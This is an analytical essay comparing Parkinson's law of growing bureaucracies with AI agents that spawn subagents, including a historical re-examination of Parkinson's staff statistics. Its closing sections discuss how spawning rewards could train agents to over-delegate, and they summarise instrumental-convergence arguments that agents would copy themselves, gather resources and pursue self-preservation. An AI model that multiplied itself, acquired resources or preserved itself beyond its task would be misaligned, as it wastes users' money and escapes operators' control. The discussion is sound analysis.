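# Parkinson's Law of Multiplying Subordinates and AI Agents That Spawn Subagents

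## Parkinson's argument and AI agents that start other agents

Parkinson's law is the claim that the staff of a public office grows at much the same rate whether its work increases, shrinks or disappears. The British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) set it out in a satirical essay for *The Economist*, published the week a Royal Commission reported on the British civil service. He argued that staff numbers grow because officials want subordinates rather than rivals and make work for each other.

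AI agents can now start other AI agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a shell, which runs typed commands. One of those tools may start a second agent to do part of the task. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these products, noted in March that coding agents widely supported the feature. A new agent needs a few lines of instructions and some computing time, while a new official needs a salary, a desk and eventually a pension. If officials multiplied despite the expense, agents might multiply faster, and their users would pay for work that one agent could have done.

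### Official A and his six subordinates

Parkinson's essay describes a civil servant, A, who feels overworked. It doesn't matter whether he really is; Parkinson suggests that A may just be middle-aged and slowing down. A can resign, but then he loses his pension. He can share the work with a colleague of equal rank, B, but B would then compete with him to replace their superior, W, when W retires. Or he can ask for two juniors, C and D. Parkinson doubts that any civil servant has ever chosen anything but the juniors.

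A needs two subordinates to protect his rank. If he hired only C, the two men would divide the work, and C would have nearly the standing that A had just refused to B. C would also be A's only possible successor. With both C and D in the office, each fears the other's promotion and knows only his own half of the work, so A is the only one who understands all of it. A would therefore ask for two subordinates even if he had too little spare work for one.

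C then complains that he is overworked in turn, and A recommends two assistants for him. To avoid a quarrel, A also recommends two for D, whose position is much the same. With the arrival of E, F, G and H, A has six people under him and is practically certain of his promotion. Seven officials now do what one did before. After A's first complaint of overwork, which may have been imaginary, none of these steps depends on the amount of work. This is Parkinson's first factor, the multiplication of subordinates: "An official wants to multiply subordinates, not rivals."

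The second factor, the multiplication of work, keeps the seven busy. Parkinson follows one incoming document around the office. E decides that it belongs to F. F drafts a reply for C, who rewrites it heavily and consults D, who asks G to deal with it. G goes on leave and gives the file to H. H writes a minute (an internal note), D signs it, and C revises his draft accordingly and gives the new version to A. By then the file has made nine stops, two of them with C and two with D.

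A is busy because he has a staff to manage. He has had to settle G's leave. He worries about H's health, F's pay supplement and E's request for a transfer, and he must decide whether C or D will succeed him. He could be excused for signing the draft unread, but he is conscientious, so he reads it, strikes out what C and H added, goes back to F's version, corrects the English and sends the reply he would have written without the other six. He leaves for home late in the evening.

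The waste in this office becomes visible when someone compares the reply that seven people produced with the one A would have produced alone. The same comparison is needed for agents. An inspector who checked only whether everyone in the office was working would find nothing wrong.

### The law and the better-known line

Most people who cite Parkinson's law mean the sentence that opens his essay, "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion," rather than his law of multiplying subordinates. Parkinson presents that sentence as a commonplace observation, not as his discovery. His example is an elderly lady who spends a whole day sending her niece a postcard, which would take a busy man three minutes.

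That claim is about one person and one task, but the rest of the argument depends on it. If paperwork can stretch to fill whatever time people have, an office can be overstaffed and still fully occupied, so there "need be" little relationship between its size and its work. It doesn't explain why anyone would overstaff the office. The two factors explain that, and Parkinson uses them to reach the much stronger claim that the number of officials and the quantity of work are "not related to each other at all."

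Parkinson contributed to the later confusion between his law about staff and the line that work expands to fill the time available. In the book that followed, *Parkinson's Law*, he dropped the remark that the line was a commonplace and opened with it as a flat statement. When the book came out in Britain, The Spectator's *Westminster Commentary* (1958) gave the line as the law itself and treated the two factors as corollaries. In *Revisiting Parkinson's Law*, Newport calls the line the "personal version" and credits the writer Tim Ferriss with popularizing it. The law about staff is the relevant one for agents that start other agents.

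The essay is a parody of social science, so it is fair to ask how seriously to take it. Its mathematical formula adds man-hours to years, and the book's preface credits an unseen "vast and costly research establishment". Sebestyén (2022), in *Parkinson's Law and an Ironic Rhetoric of Management*, reads the phrase "not related to each other at all" as deliberate exaggeration, meant to warn readers not to take it for a universal truth, but still finds that the book offers real insight into how organisations work. The columnist at The Spectator similarly thought in 1958 that Parkinson's joking had a serious purpose.

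The serious part of Parkinson's argument is that everybody in a growing office works hard, yet the office would have achieved as much without most of them. This contradicts both the politicians and taxpayers who assumed that a growing staff must have more work to do and the cynics who assumed that the extra officials must be idle. In support, Parkinson offered staff counts from the Admiralty and the Colonial Office, which grew while the navy and the empire shrank. Someone who laughs at his formula can still ask whether an organisation's headcount depends on how much work it has.

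### A research question and three subagents

Suppose a user asks an agent to explain the semiconductor shortage. This agent, called the orchestrator, divides the task among other agents, called subagents, and combines what they find. It writes three briefs, one on the chip shortage that hit carmakers in 2021, one on supply chains in 2025 and one on government money for new factories. For each brief, it starts, or "spawns", a subagent with its own instructions. Each subagent searches the web, reads pages, searches again and writes a short report. The orchestrator reads the three reports and either answers the user or spawns more subagents to fill a gap.

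Headcount can mean the total number of agents created or the number running at once. In this case, the task creates three subagents however the orchestrator schedules them, but the number running at once is three if they work in parallel and one if they work in sequence.

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and companies bill by the token. In August 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* listed a price of 10 dollars per million tokens the model reads and 50 dollars per million it writes. The context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory, is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of 200,000. A model's accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect known as context rot, so it is still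 useful to keep unneeded text out of a large window.

Suppose each of the three subagents reads 60,000 tokens of web pages and returns a 1,000-token report. A single agent that did all three parts would finish with 180,000 tokens of pages in its context window, which would nearly fill Haiku's. The orchestrator finishes with only 3,000 tokens of reports. But all 180,000 tokens still pass through some model, along with the briefs and reports, and someone pays for them. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, warns that such runs use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs.

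The arrangement depends on the orchestrator's description of the task. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal AI agent, the orchestrator and subagent communicate only through text. The orchestrator describes the task in ordinary language and receives the result without the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a normal subagent does not see the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read. It gets a summary of the task, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's general rules.

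A short brief can therefore go badly wrong. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version in which the orchestrator gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Copying everything into the brief doesn't solve the problem either. *AOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system whose orchestrator designs its subagents as it goes, compared three ways of briefing them on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Subagents that got only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while those that got the orchestrator's entire context had to work through irrelevant material. Subagents scored highest when the orchestrator selected which context to pass on, though 50 tasks is a small sample.

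### Reasons to delegate

Official A wanted subordinates C and D for career reasons, whereas the task itself can give an orchestrator good reason to start subagents.

The obvious benefit of subagents is speed. The three parts of the semiconductor question do not depend on each other, so three subagents can work on them simultaneously, and the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, limits how much time this can save. If the second step needs the output of the first, extra agents save no time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a single session for such chains, for small jobs, and for several changes to the same file, where parallel agents interfere with each other. OpenAI likewise suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading.

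A fresh context is a reason to start a subagent even when speed doesn't matter. A test run may produce thousands of lines of output, of which the orchestrator needs two. If a subagent runs the tests and reports only the failures, the rest of the output never enters the orchestrator's context window.

Subagents can also have different tools and models. Claude Code comes with a subagent called Explore, which searches code and has no tools for changing files, so it cannot damage what it reads. Users can also save money by sending simple work to a cheaper model, which Anthropic mentions in its documentation as a reason to use subagents.

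The last good reason to start a subagent is to get an independent check. An agent that has worked on a program for an hour has its own assumptions and rejected alternatives in its context. A reviewer that starts fresh has none of them and may notice what the first agent overlooked. The check is not fully independent, because a subagent in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the main agent, and two copies of one model may well overlook the same things.

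All of these reasons depend on the structure of the task, and Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make that dependence exact in *When to Use Subagents*. They draw an agent's run as a graph whose links show how its parts depend on each other, then look for bridge edges, which are links whose removal splits the run into pieces that need nothing further from each other. In their experiments on long tasks, subagents tended to help where such links were sparse, while a single agent often did better on tightly coupled work. Adding more agents or levels of agents did not reliably help.

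Current products allow more levels. In Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents. For instance, a reviewer can start one checker for each fault it finds, which gives the same structure as A's office with C and D in the middle. Some designers restrict what a subagent can delegate. In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing what an agent keeps in its context, a subagent must state which part of the work it will keep before it can delegate the rest. If it would hand over everything, the system refuses the call and tells it to do the work directly. This rule would have stopped E from simply passing the document to F. It does not apply when an agent splits its work into parallel tasks, so it would still have allowed C's two assistants.

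Parkinson's two factors raise two questions about agents. The first is whether they over-delegate, meaning that they start subagents for a task that one agent would do as well alone. Detecting this requires giving the same task to a single agent and comparing the results and the cost, as one would compare the reply A writes alone with the office's.

Parkinson's second factor, that officials make work for each other, applies to subagents only when one agent's output becomes another's task. The two subagents that searched the same supply chains duplicated work, which is wasteful but does not meet that condition. An orchestrator that must read, reconcile and correct many reports comes closer, because it is in the same position as Parkinson's official A at the end of the day. Anthropic warns that many detailed reports can also use up much of the main agent's context. Subagents that could message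 each other directly would have a second way to create work, as when the file passed from F to C to D in Parkinson's example.

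## The Admiralty and Colonial Office staff figures, and later tests of the law

Parkinson wrote that his law "must rest mainly on statistical proofs", and he took them from two departments, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, and the Colonial Office, which supervised British colonies. People still cite the Admiralty figures as fact. *Many more Admirals than ships* (Redwood, 2026), a British politician's blog post, calls the book both a satire and a documentary, and repeats that officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569 while capital ships fell from 62 to 20. Parkinson did not invent these numbers, but he misdated the most important one. The Admiralty's staff grew fivefold during the First World War, then shrank for most of the period when he says it was growing.

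### Parkinson's figures and his growth rate

Parkinson began with the Admiralty because he thought its responsibilities were easier to measure than those of other departments. The table in Parkinson's essay compares two years:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |
| Officials and clerks in the dockyards | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
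| Navy officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships. The Washington Naval Agreement limited the size of the fleet from 1922, so Parkinson could also rule out that the Admiralty was hiring for a bigger navy.

Parkinson divides the rise in Admiralty officials, 78.45% before rounding, by 14 years and gets 5.6% a year. That is the average yearly increase as a share of the 1914 staff, but his formula measures each year's growth against the previous year's total. Because that total keeps rising, growth of about 4.2% a year is enough to take the staff from 2,000 to 3,569 in 14 years, so he should have used 4.2%.

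Parkinson gives the Colonial Office's staff as 372 officials in 1935, 450 in 1939, 817 in 1943, 1,139 in 1947 and 1,661 in 1954. He considers this better evidence than the Admiralty figures because the office did almost nothing but administration and the empire was in decline. He calculates growth of 5.24% a year for 1935–39 and 6.55% for 1947–54, averages the two to 5.89%, and calls the result "markedly similar" to the Admiralty's rate. The match is looser with compounding, which gives 4.9% and 5.5% for the Colonial Office and 4.2% for the Admiralty.

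Parkinson leaves 1939 to 1947 out of his Colonial Office calculation because he wants a peacetime rate. More than half of the office's growth, 689 of 1,289 officials, came in those eight years. Leaving them out would be reasonable if he had treated both departments alike, but his 14 years of Admiralty figures include the whole of the First World War.

### A formula that adds years to man-hours

From these rates Parkinson arrives at an average of about 5¾% a year and a formula for any department "not actually at war". In Parkinson's essay in *The Economist* it reads:

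x = (2km + P) / n

The 1957 book has the letter l in place of P:

x = (2km + l) / n

Here x is the number of new staff needed each year, and k is the number of officials who seek promotion by appointing subordinates. P (or l) is the number of years between an official's appointment and retirement, m is the number of man-hours the department spends answering internal minutes, and n is the number of "effective units" it administers. The percentage growth is 100x divided by the previous year's staff. Parkinson says this will "invariably" lie between 5.17% and 6.56%, and his two Colonial Office rates fall just inside that range.

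The formula cannot work because it adds an amount of labour, 2km, to a number of years, P. For a department with 10 ambitious officials, 1,000 man-hours spent answering internal memos, 40-year careers and 20 units to administer, it gives (20,000 + 40) / 20, or 1,002 new staff a year. If the same labour is counted in man-minutes, m becomes 60,000 and the formula gives 60,002 new staff a year.

The formula also contradicts the law it is supposed to express. Because n is the divisor, a department that loses half its units hires twice as many people, but Parkinson claimed that the amount of work makes no difference. In the preface to the book, he thanks the "higher mathematician with whose science the reader is occasionally blinded". The formula is part of the parody, so its failure is not evidence against the two factors, but the staff counts should be taken more seriously.

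### The 3,569 officials belong to 1924

Members of Parliament often asked in the 1920s why the Admiralty was so large, and ministers answered with staff figures. According to Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament, the Admiralty employed 3,569 people on 1 February 1924. The same answer lists 62,439 people at its "outport establishments", the dockyards and other sites away from headquarters, of whom 4,558 were officials and clerks. Parkinson gives all three numbers for 1928. He lists the 4,558 officials separately from the 62,439 dockyard workers, although the larger figure already includes them.

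The starting figure is also slightly wrong. The Admiralty had 2,072 staff in July 1914, and rounding this down to 2,000 raises the increase from 72% to 78%. Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* gives a headquarters staff of 3,195 on 1 October 1927, close to Parkinson's supposed end date, which is an increase of 54%.

Answers in Hansard (1920), Hansard (1922), Hansard (1925) and Hansard (1930) fill in the years around these two counts:

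| Date | Admiralty headquarters staff |
| --- | --- |
| July 1914 | 2,072 |
| November 1918 | 10,637 |
| January 1920 | 7,338 |
| May 1920 | 6,472 |
| February 1922 | 4,411 |
| February 1924 | 3,569 |
| October 1925 | 3,328 |
| October 1927 | 3,195 |
| 1929–30 | 2,932 |

The counts may not cover the same people (the one for 1924 includes the staff of a chart-making establishment at Cricklewood), but the pattern is too strong for that to matter. All of the net growth happened during the war. Parkinson's formula covers only peacetime, when the staff fell by more than 70%. The staff did grow slightly at times during that decline, for example from the 3,154 that Hansard (1927) gives for July 1927 to 3,195 that October. Parkinson admits that the increase was less regular than his average suggests and promises to return to the point, but he never does.

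Parkinson's later Admiralty figures, 8,118 staff in 1935 and 33,788 in 1954, probably include staff outside headquarters. Headquarters staff would have had to nearly triple between 1930 and 1935 to reach 8,118. In 1927 the Admiralty had 8,917 non-industrial civilian staff, 2,937 at headquarters and 5,980 elsewhere, so 8,118 looks like a count of that larger group. Redwood's account treats 2,000, 3,569 and 33,788 as counts of the same group of officials. Parkinson was more careful about the later numbers, and warned in the book that additions such as the Fleet Air Arm, the navy's aviation branch, made it hard to compare one year with another.

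Even by the corrected figures, the navy had 30% fewer men at the end of 1927 than in 1914, while its headquarters had 54% more staff. Whether or not Parkinson's law is the reason, the growth in staff alongside a shrinking navy needs an explanation.

### What the extra officials were doing

The navy had shrunk less than the number of capital ships suggests. *British Admiralty* (1928), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, put the number of ships of all kinds in commission or reserve at 619 in 1914 and 394 at the later date, a fall of 36%, compared with 68% for capital ships. A. V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the Admiralty in 1930, told the Commons that the size of the fleet had only "a remote bearing" on the work at headquarters.

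Ministers had an obvious interest in this argument, but William Bridgeman, then the minister in charge of the Admiralty, supported it with details. In November 1925 he published a long explanation that included a breakdown of the accounts department, the Admiralty's largest, which had grown from 424 people to 667. Of the 243 additional people, 97 handled a new marriage allowance for sailors and the allotments from sailors' pay, which the navy now paid weekly instead of monthly. Another 44 issued war medals and prize money, and 47 dealt mainly with pay that now varied with the cost of living and with more complicated income tax. Fifteen worked on pensions and another 15 on contractors' claims. Only the remaining 25 came under the vague heading of extra work in all other branches.

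The weekly payments show why counting ships and sailors is a misleading way to judge how much work the pay clerks had. If the same proportion of sailors sent money home, a navy with 30% fewer men would make about three times as many payments after switching from monthly to weekly.

Technology also added work. Bridgeman reported that the list of naval stores had grown from about 33,000 items to 76,000. The fleet had switched from Welsh coal to oil, most of it foreign, so the Admiralty had to run its own fuelling stations, reserves and tankers. The department for guns, ammunition, torpedoes and mines was nearly two and a half times its pre-war size, and Bridgeman blamed its earlier lack of staff for serious failures during the war.

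Parkinson anticipated the objection about technology. He replied that new equipment should have increased the technical staff in the dockyards, yet the number of dockyard officials grew by only 40% while the number of officials in London grew by nearly 80%. He concluded that every new foreman or electrical engineer at Portsmouth had required two more clerks in London. This confuses growth rates with numbers of people. On his own figures, the dockyards gained 1,309 officials and London gained 1,569, or 1.2 for each new dockyard official. The London officials also weren't all clerks. A second answer in Hansard (1924), from March of that year, mentions 65 draughtsmen and others on loan from the dockyards to design new cruisers, as well as about 250 people still clearing up work from the war.

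The 1914 baseline also matters because the Admiralty then had only the beginnings of a Naval Staff, the group of officers who plan operations. Hamilton's *The Making of the Modern Admiralty*, a history that runs to 1927, says the post-war decision to keep such a staff in peacetime took account of the main lessons of the naval war. According to Hansard (1933), the number of naval and marine officers working at the Admiralty rose from 121 in January 1914 to 212 in January 1933, mainly because of the Naval Staff. If the Admiralty had too few people in 1914, some of the later growth was a correction. Bridgeman claimed that practically every section had been understaffed and overworked before the war, though Parkinson's official A also begins by complaining of overwork.

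Other parts of Bridgeman's explanation support Parkinson more directly. Stricter Treasury control of spending had created "much more correspondence and discussion". The larger Naval Staff needed more civilians in other departments, and the extra buildings housing the staff needed more messengers and cleaners. In each case officials had created work for other people in government, which is Parkinson's second factor. Bridgeman gave no numbers for these effects, so they could account for ten jobs or several hundred.

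The Ashburton Guardian reported that Parliament's Select Committee on the Estimates, which examined government spending, nevertheless thought the Admiralty could cut its staff substantially without harming the navy's efficiency. The same committee had also called comparisons between headquarters staff and naval personnel misleading, as a minister pointed out in Hansard (1928). These opinions are compatible, because a department can have too many staff even if the number of sailors is a poor guide to how many it needs.

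### The Colonial Office after 1947

Parkinson's Colonial Office series conflicts with figures given in Parliament. On 30 November 1955, less than two weeks after the essay appeared, the Liberal politician Jo Grimond asked why the office had grown by about 6% in eight years while its responsibilities had shrunk. Parkinson's table implies growth of 46% between 1947 and 1954. Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Colonial Secretary, did not correct the 6%. He replied that nearly 90% of the increase came from taking over two directorates that carried out land and geological surveys, and he denied that the office had lost any territorial responsibilities since 1948 (Hansard, 1955).

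A later answer, in Hansard (1958), put the number of civil servants at 422 in 1937, 1,245 in 1947 and 1,247 in 1957. On that count the office roughly tripled over a decade that included the war, then barely changed in size over the next ten years. The explanation for the rise again included new duties, such as carrying out the Colonial Development and Welfare Acts, dealing with the United Nations and preparing territories for self-government.

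Hansard (1962) supports Parkinson's final figure of 1,661, listing 1,664 approved posts in the office in 1952–53. His figures for 1947 and 1954 most likely cover different groups of staff, which would make an office of constant size appear to grow by nearly half, but the published answers do not define their terms clearly enough to prove this.

Later Colonial Office staff figures provide a better test of the law than any data Parkinson had in 1955. He had written that the office's growth was unrelated to the size "or even the existence" of the Empire. At his rate of 5.75% a year, its 1,661 officials would have grown to about 3,070 by 1965. Instead, the complement fell to 874 in 1962, and Hansard (1965) records 580 people in post in October 1965, with 41 vacancies.

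Reginald Maudling, Colonial Secretary in 1962, attributed part of the fall to colonies becoming independent and part to the transfer of work to other departments. Some of the transferred jobs presumably continued elsewhere under a different name, so that part of the fall was not a saving. Still, the office did lose posts when it lost colonies, contrary to Parkinson's law.

### Administrators in schools and hospitals

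Two departments cannot establish a general law. Sociologists studied larger groups of organisations, usually by measuring what share of the staff worked in administration. This measure is narrower than Parkinson's claim, because an organisation with a constant share of administrators could still employ too many people of every kind.

*The Effect of Changing Size upon the Internal Structure of Organizations* (Terrien and Mills, 1955), published the same year as Parkinson's essay, found that larger school districts in California had a larger proportion of their staff in administration. That fits Parkinson's account of A's office, where growth produces more supervisors, but growth could also have this effect without anybody wanting subordinates. Haire (1959) compared organisations to animals. A large animal needs lungs because its skin is too small relative to its bulk to take in enough oxygen,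 and a large organisation may likewise need functions that a small one can do without.

*Organizational Size and Functional Complexity* (Anderson and Warkov, 1961) found that larger US Veterans Administration hospitals had a smaller share of their staff in administration, the opposite of what Terrien and Mills found in school districts. General hospitals, however, had a larger share than tuberculosis hospitals, which treated a narrower range of patients. Anderson and Warkov's explanation was that varied work needs more coordination, while size by itself allows administrators to serve more people. If that is right, Terrien and Mills may have seen an effect of complexity, since a large school district tends to have more kinds of schools and services as well as more pupils.

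Both studies compared large organisations with small ones at one point in time, whereas Parkinson's law is about what happens to one organisation as its work changes. Freeman and Hannan (1975), in *Growth and Decline Processes in Organizations*, came closer to testing this by following California school districts over several years and separating those with rising enrolment from those with falling enrolment. Growing districts added both teachers and supporting staff, a group that included administrators, but shrinking districts cut teachers more readily than supporting staff.

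Suppose a district has 100 teachers and 20 supporting staff. Enrolment rises by half, and the district grows to 150 teachers and 30 supporting staff. When enrolment returns to its old level, the district goes back to 100 teachers but keeps 26 of the 30 supporting staff, six more than it started with for the same number of pupils. Another rise and fall could add more.

The Admiralty's staff followed the same pattern. It rose from 2,072 to 10,637 during the war, and more than a decade of cuts brought it down only to 2,932. The United States government also shrank after a war. *Parkinson's Law revisited* (Porter, 1980), an article about war and the growth of American government, gives a peak of 3,816,310 people in the executive branch in 1945, compared with a little over 2.8 million civil servants in 1979. The share of Americans working for the government rose from one in 463 in 1891 to one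 in 75 when Jimmy Carter took office, but not at anything close to a fixed yearly rate.

### What remains of the law for human organisations

The strong version of Parkinson's law is wrong, because staff numbers respond to the amount of work. The Admiralty shrank after the war, the Colonial Office shrank as colonies became independent, and school districts hired when enrolment rose. Parkinson's figures also don't support a natural growth rate of 5% to 7% a year.

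A weaker version of the law is more plausible. Organisations add administrators when work increases and are slower to remove them when it decreases, so an office can remain larger than its current work requires. Officials also create some work for each other, as Bridgeman inadvertently confirmed when he explained the Admiralty's growth, though nobody in these debates measured how much.

The evidence is weakest for the motive in Parkinson's first factor. Headcount can rise because an official wants two subordinates to protect his rank, or because he has 160,000 war medals to send out. Slow cuts do not prove ambition either. A manager may keep people because dismissing them is painful, their skills would be hard to replace, or he expects the work to return.

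Even a perfect count of staff could not show whether the Admiralty was overstaffed, because nobody could run the navy of 1924 again with the 1914 staff of 2,072 and compare the results. Researchers can do this experiment with AI agents by running the same task again with fewer of them.

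## What would make agents multiply as officials do

Parkinson's formula cannot supply a prediction to test in an experiment on agents, because it adds years to man-hours. *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) models his office in a mathematically consistent way. In this model, a staff grows because last year's recruits stay and acquire juniors of their own. A subagent that ends when it reports back cannot add to that kind of growth. It can still start other agents during a task, but that is a different process and needs a different mathematical model.

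### A staff that grows by promotion

Klimek and colleagues divide an office into juniors and promoted officials. Everyone enters as a junior. Each year a junior has a probability p of being promoted, and every promotion brings in r new juniors. Everyone has a probability γ (gamma) of quitting, and a share q of the juniors reaches retirement age and leaves.

Leaving retirement aside, a share 1 − γ − p of this year's juniors will still be juniors next year, and rp new ones will join them for each junior now in the office. Adding the two and then allowing for retirement gives the yearly growth factor:

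(1 − γ + (r − 1)p)(1 − q)

A factor of 1.05 means growth of 5% a year. In the long run the promoted officials increase at the same rate as the juniors, so the factor applies to the whole staff.

If nobody retires, the staff grows when (r − 1)p is larger than γ. Parkinson's requirement of at least two subordinates matters because with r = 1, each promotion brings in only one junior to replace the person who moved up. Then (r − 1)p is zero, and the staff eventually shrinks as people quit.

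Parkinson claimed average growth of about 5.75% a year. With r = 2 and γ = 0.01, the value that Klimek and colleagues use in their chart of growing and shrinking offices, this requires 1 − 0.01 + p = 1.0575, so p = 0.0675. About one junior in 15 must be promoted each year. In an office of 4,000 people, half of them juniors, 135 juniors move up and 270 new ones arrive. Forty people quit, so the office grows by 230, or 5.75%. Ignoring retirement barely changes the result. With 40-year careers, q is about 0.05%, because almost every junior has been promoted or has quit by then.

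The model has no term for the amount of work, so it assumes what Parkinson claimed and cannot be evidence that he was right. It also uses his staff figures as he gave them. It puts promotion before subordinates, whereas Parkinson's A acquires subordinates first and is promoted because of them. The model does show how much growth depends on officials staying. With γ at 0.01, 99 of every 100 officials are still there a year later, and the juniors among them may get juniors of their own.

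### Subagents that end when they report back

An ordinary subagent stops running once it has reported its result, so the next task begins with one orchestrator, however many agents the last task used. Within a task, though, subagents may start their own subagents, and the total can become large.

Mathematicians call this a branching process, and first used it to study how family names die out. If each agent starts m others on average, the orchestrator starts m subagents, those start m² more, and so on. The expected total number of agents over the task, including the orchestrator, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1.

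| Average number each agent starts (m) | Expected number created per task |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

A small change in m therefore matters much more when m is close to 1 than when it is low. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an agent to the average task, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

The number of agents per task also varies widely around the average. Suppose m is 0.9 and the number of subagents each agent starts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. More than half of all tasks then use only one or two agents, but a few use so many that the standard deviation is 30, three times the average. Someone who tried the product on five or six tasks could easily conclude that it rarely delegates.

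If m is above 1, the expected total has no limit, and only a cap on the number of agents or levels of delegation is sure to stop the process. In Parkinson's office, m is 2 and the process stops after two rounds. A is joined by C and D, then by E, F, G and H, for a total of seven officials. After ten rounds there would be 2,047. Even so, some tasks end by themselves when m is above 1. If each agent has a 60% chance of starting two others and a 40% chance of starting none, m is 1.2, but two-thirds of tasks end without a cap. The remaining third grow until they reach the product's cap.

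A constant m is a strong assumption, because delegation normally makes the pieces of work smaller. In the semiconductor example, the orchestrator gave three subagents a third of the question each, and they started no subagents of their own, so there were four agents in total. In Official A's office, C had at most half of A's work but still got two assistants, as A had. An agent that multiplies as Parkinson's officials do would start as many subagents for a small piece of work as for a large one.

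### More agents per task and a growing staff

The number of agents per task can rise without the company building up a staff. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day on a model with m = 0.5, which creates about 2,000 agents a day. If it switches to a newer model with m = 0.9, it creates about 10,000. If each agent runs for six minutes, an average of only about 42 are running at any time. The company may be wasting a lot of money, but it can return to the older model and create 2,000 agents again the next day. By contrast, the Admiralty took more than a decade to cut the staff it had acquired during the First World War.

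The company's staff would keep growing only if agents outlived their tasks. The company might give each agent a continuing duty, such as watching a mailbox or checking a database every night, and let it start others. Suppose each standing agent starts m others in a week, and a share s of all the agents, old and new, survives to the end of the week. The headcount, now meaning the number of agents that exist at one moment, changes each week by a factor of s(1 + m). If half the agents survive the week, each must start more than one other for the headcount to grow. If 99% survive, one new agent for every 99 replaces the losses, and any more produces growth. If none survive, the headcount falls to zero whatever the value of m.

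Over-delegation within a task can therefore be severe without any growth from month to month, and standing agents can multiply steadily even if they rarely start other agents. Anyone who reports that agents are multiplying should say which has happened.

### Parkinson's motives and what could replace them

Parkinson's official A is motivated by promotion, fear of a rival, his pension, and status, since subordinates will "add to his consequence," or importance. An agent has no career, so none of these motives carries over directly, but other things could still make agents multiply.

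A training reward is the closest substitute for promotion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the score includes points for starting subagents, the model will learn to start them even when they don't improve the answer, much as A hires C and D to get W's job. The developers of the model Kimi K2.5 used such a reward. The model doesn't need to think about its future as A does, because the reward has already shaped its habits.

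A score that counts only correct answers has a weaker effect. It neither rewards nor penalises a useless subagent, but it favours one that raises the chance of a correct answer from 90.0% to 90.1%, however many tokens that takes.

An agent may multiply subagents without any ambition of its own. If a user tells it to delegate as much as possible, it may start ten simply because he asked. The user then has A's role, so his motives are the ones to examine.

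Fear of rivals has no obvious counterpart among agents. An orchestrator usually holds its position only until the task ends, and no subagent can take it over, so it has no reason to want two subagents who each fear the other's promotion. The result can still look like A's office, since only the orchestrator sees every part of the work. But this happens because agents have separate context windows, so it isn't evidence of motive.

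The official's desire for status has no counterpart in agents either, although the people who run agents may gain importance from having many of them. Credit in training is a closer counterpart to the pension that keeps A from resigning. An agent can "resign" by stopping and reporting that it cannot finish, but if its training gave no credit for unfinished tasks, it will have learned to try almost anything else first, including spawning subagents.

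Parkinson also assumes that A does not pay C and D. If their salaries came out of his, he might decide that he could manage alone. An orchestrator usually doesn't pay for its subagents either. At Claude Fable 5's prices, the three semiconductor subagents would cost the user at least $1.95. Unless someone gives the orchestrator a budget or subtracts the cost from its training score, that cost doesn't affect what it does.

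An agent may also over-delegate without any motive, because it misjudges the task. Parkinson allows for this, since A's overwork may be imaginary. Misjudgement alone should produce too many subagents on some tasks and too few on others, while a reward for spawning should mostly produce too many.

### Are more copies useful for almost any goal?

An agent might have a motive to multiply even if it were neither rewarded for spawning nor instructed to do it. More copies of itself, or more subagents, might help with almost any goal, in which case a capable agent would have a reason to create them whatever its goal was. Philosophers call this reasoning instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to "make copies of itself" and acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions.

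Bostrom (2012) argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would help them achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Subagents fall under resources because they let an agent use more computing power.

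Bostrom also considered the objection that an agent with no competitors and none of A's social motives might acquire only modest resources, since people accumulate a great deal for the sake of status. He thought this did not follow, because the agent could use more resources to think faster, make backups or build defences. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might never stop. It could keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gave up nothing by checking, it would always have a reason to check again.

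The same thing could happen with subagents that review a program. Suppose the program has a 16% chance of containing a fault, and each review halves the remaining chance. The first five reviews remove 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 percentage points. If a review costs as much as a 1.5-point reduction is worth, the orchestrator should stop after three. If reviews cost the orchestrator nothing, it always has a reason to run another. In practice the benefit would probably fall faster, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same faults, but it need not reach zero. The cost of a review to the orchestrator therefore matters as much as the orchestrator's goal. Bostrom accepted that agents without an easy way to acquire resources might often find that acquiring them isn't worthwhile.

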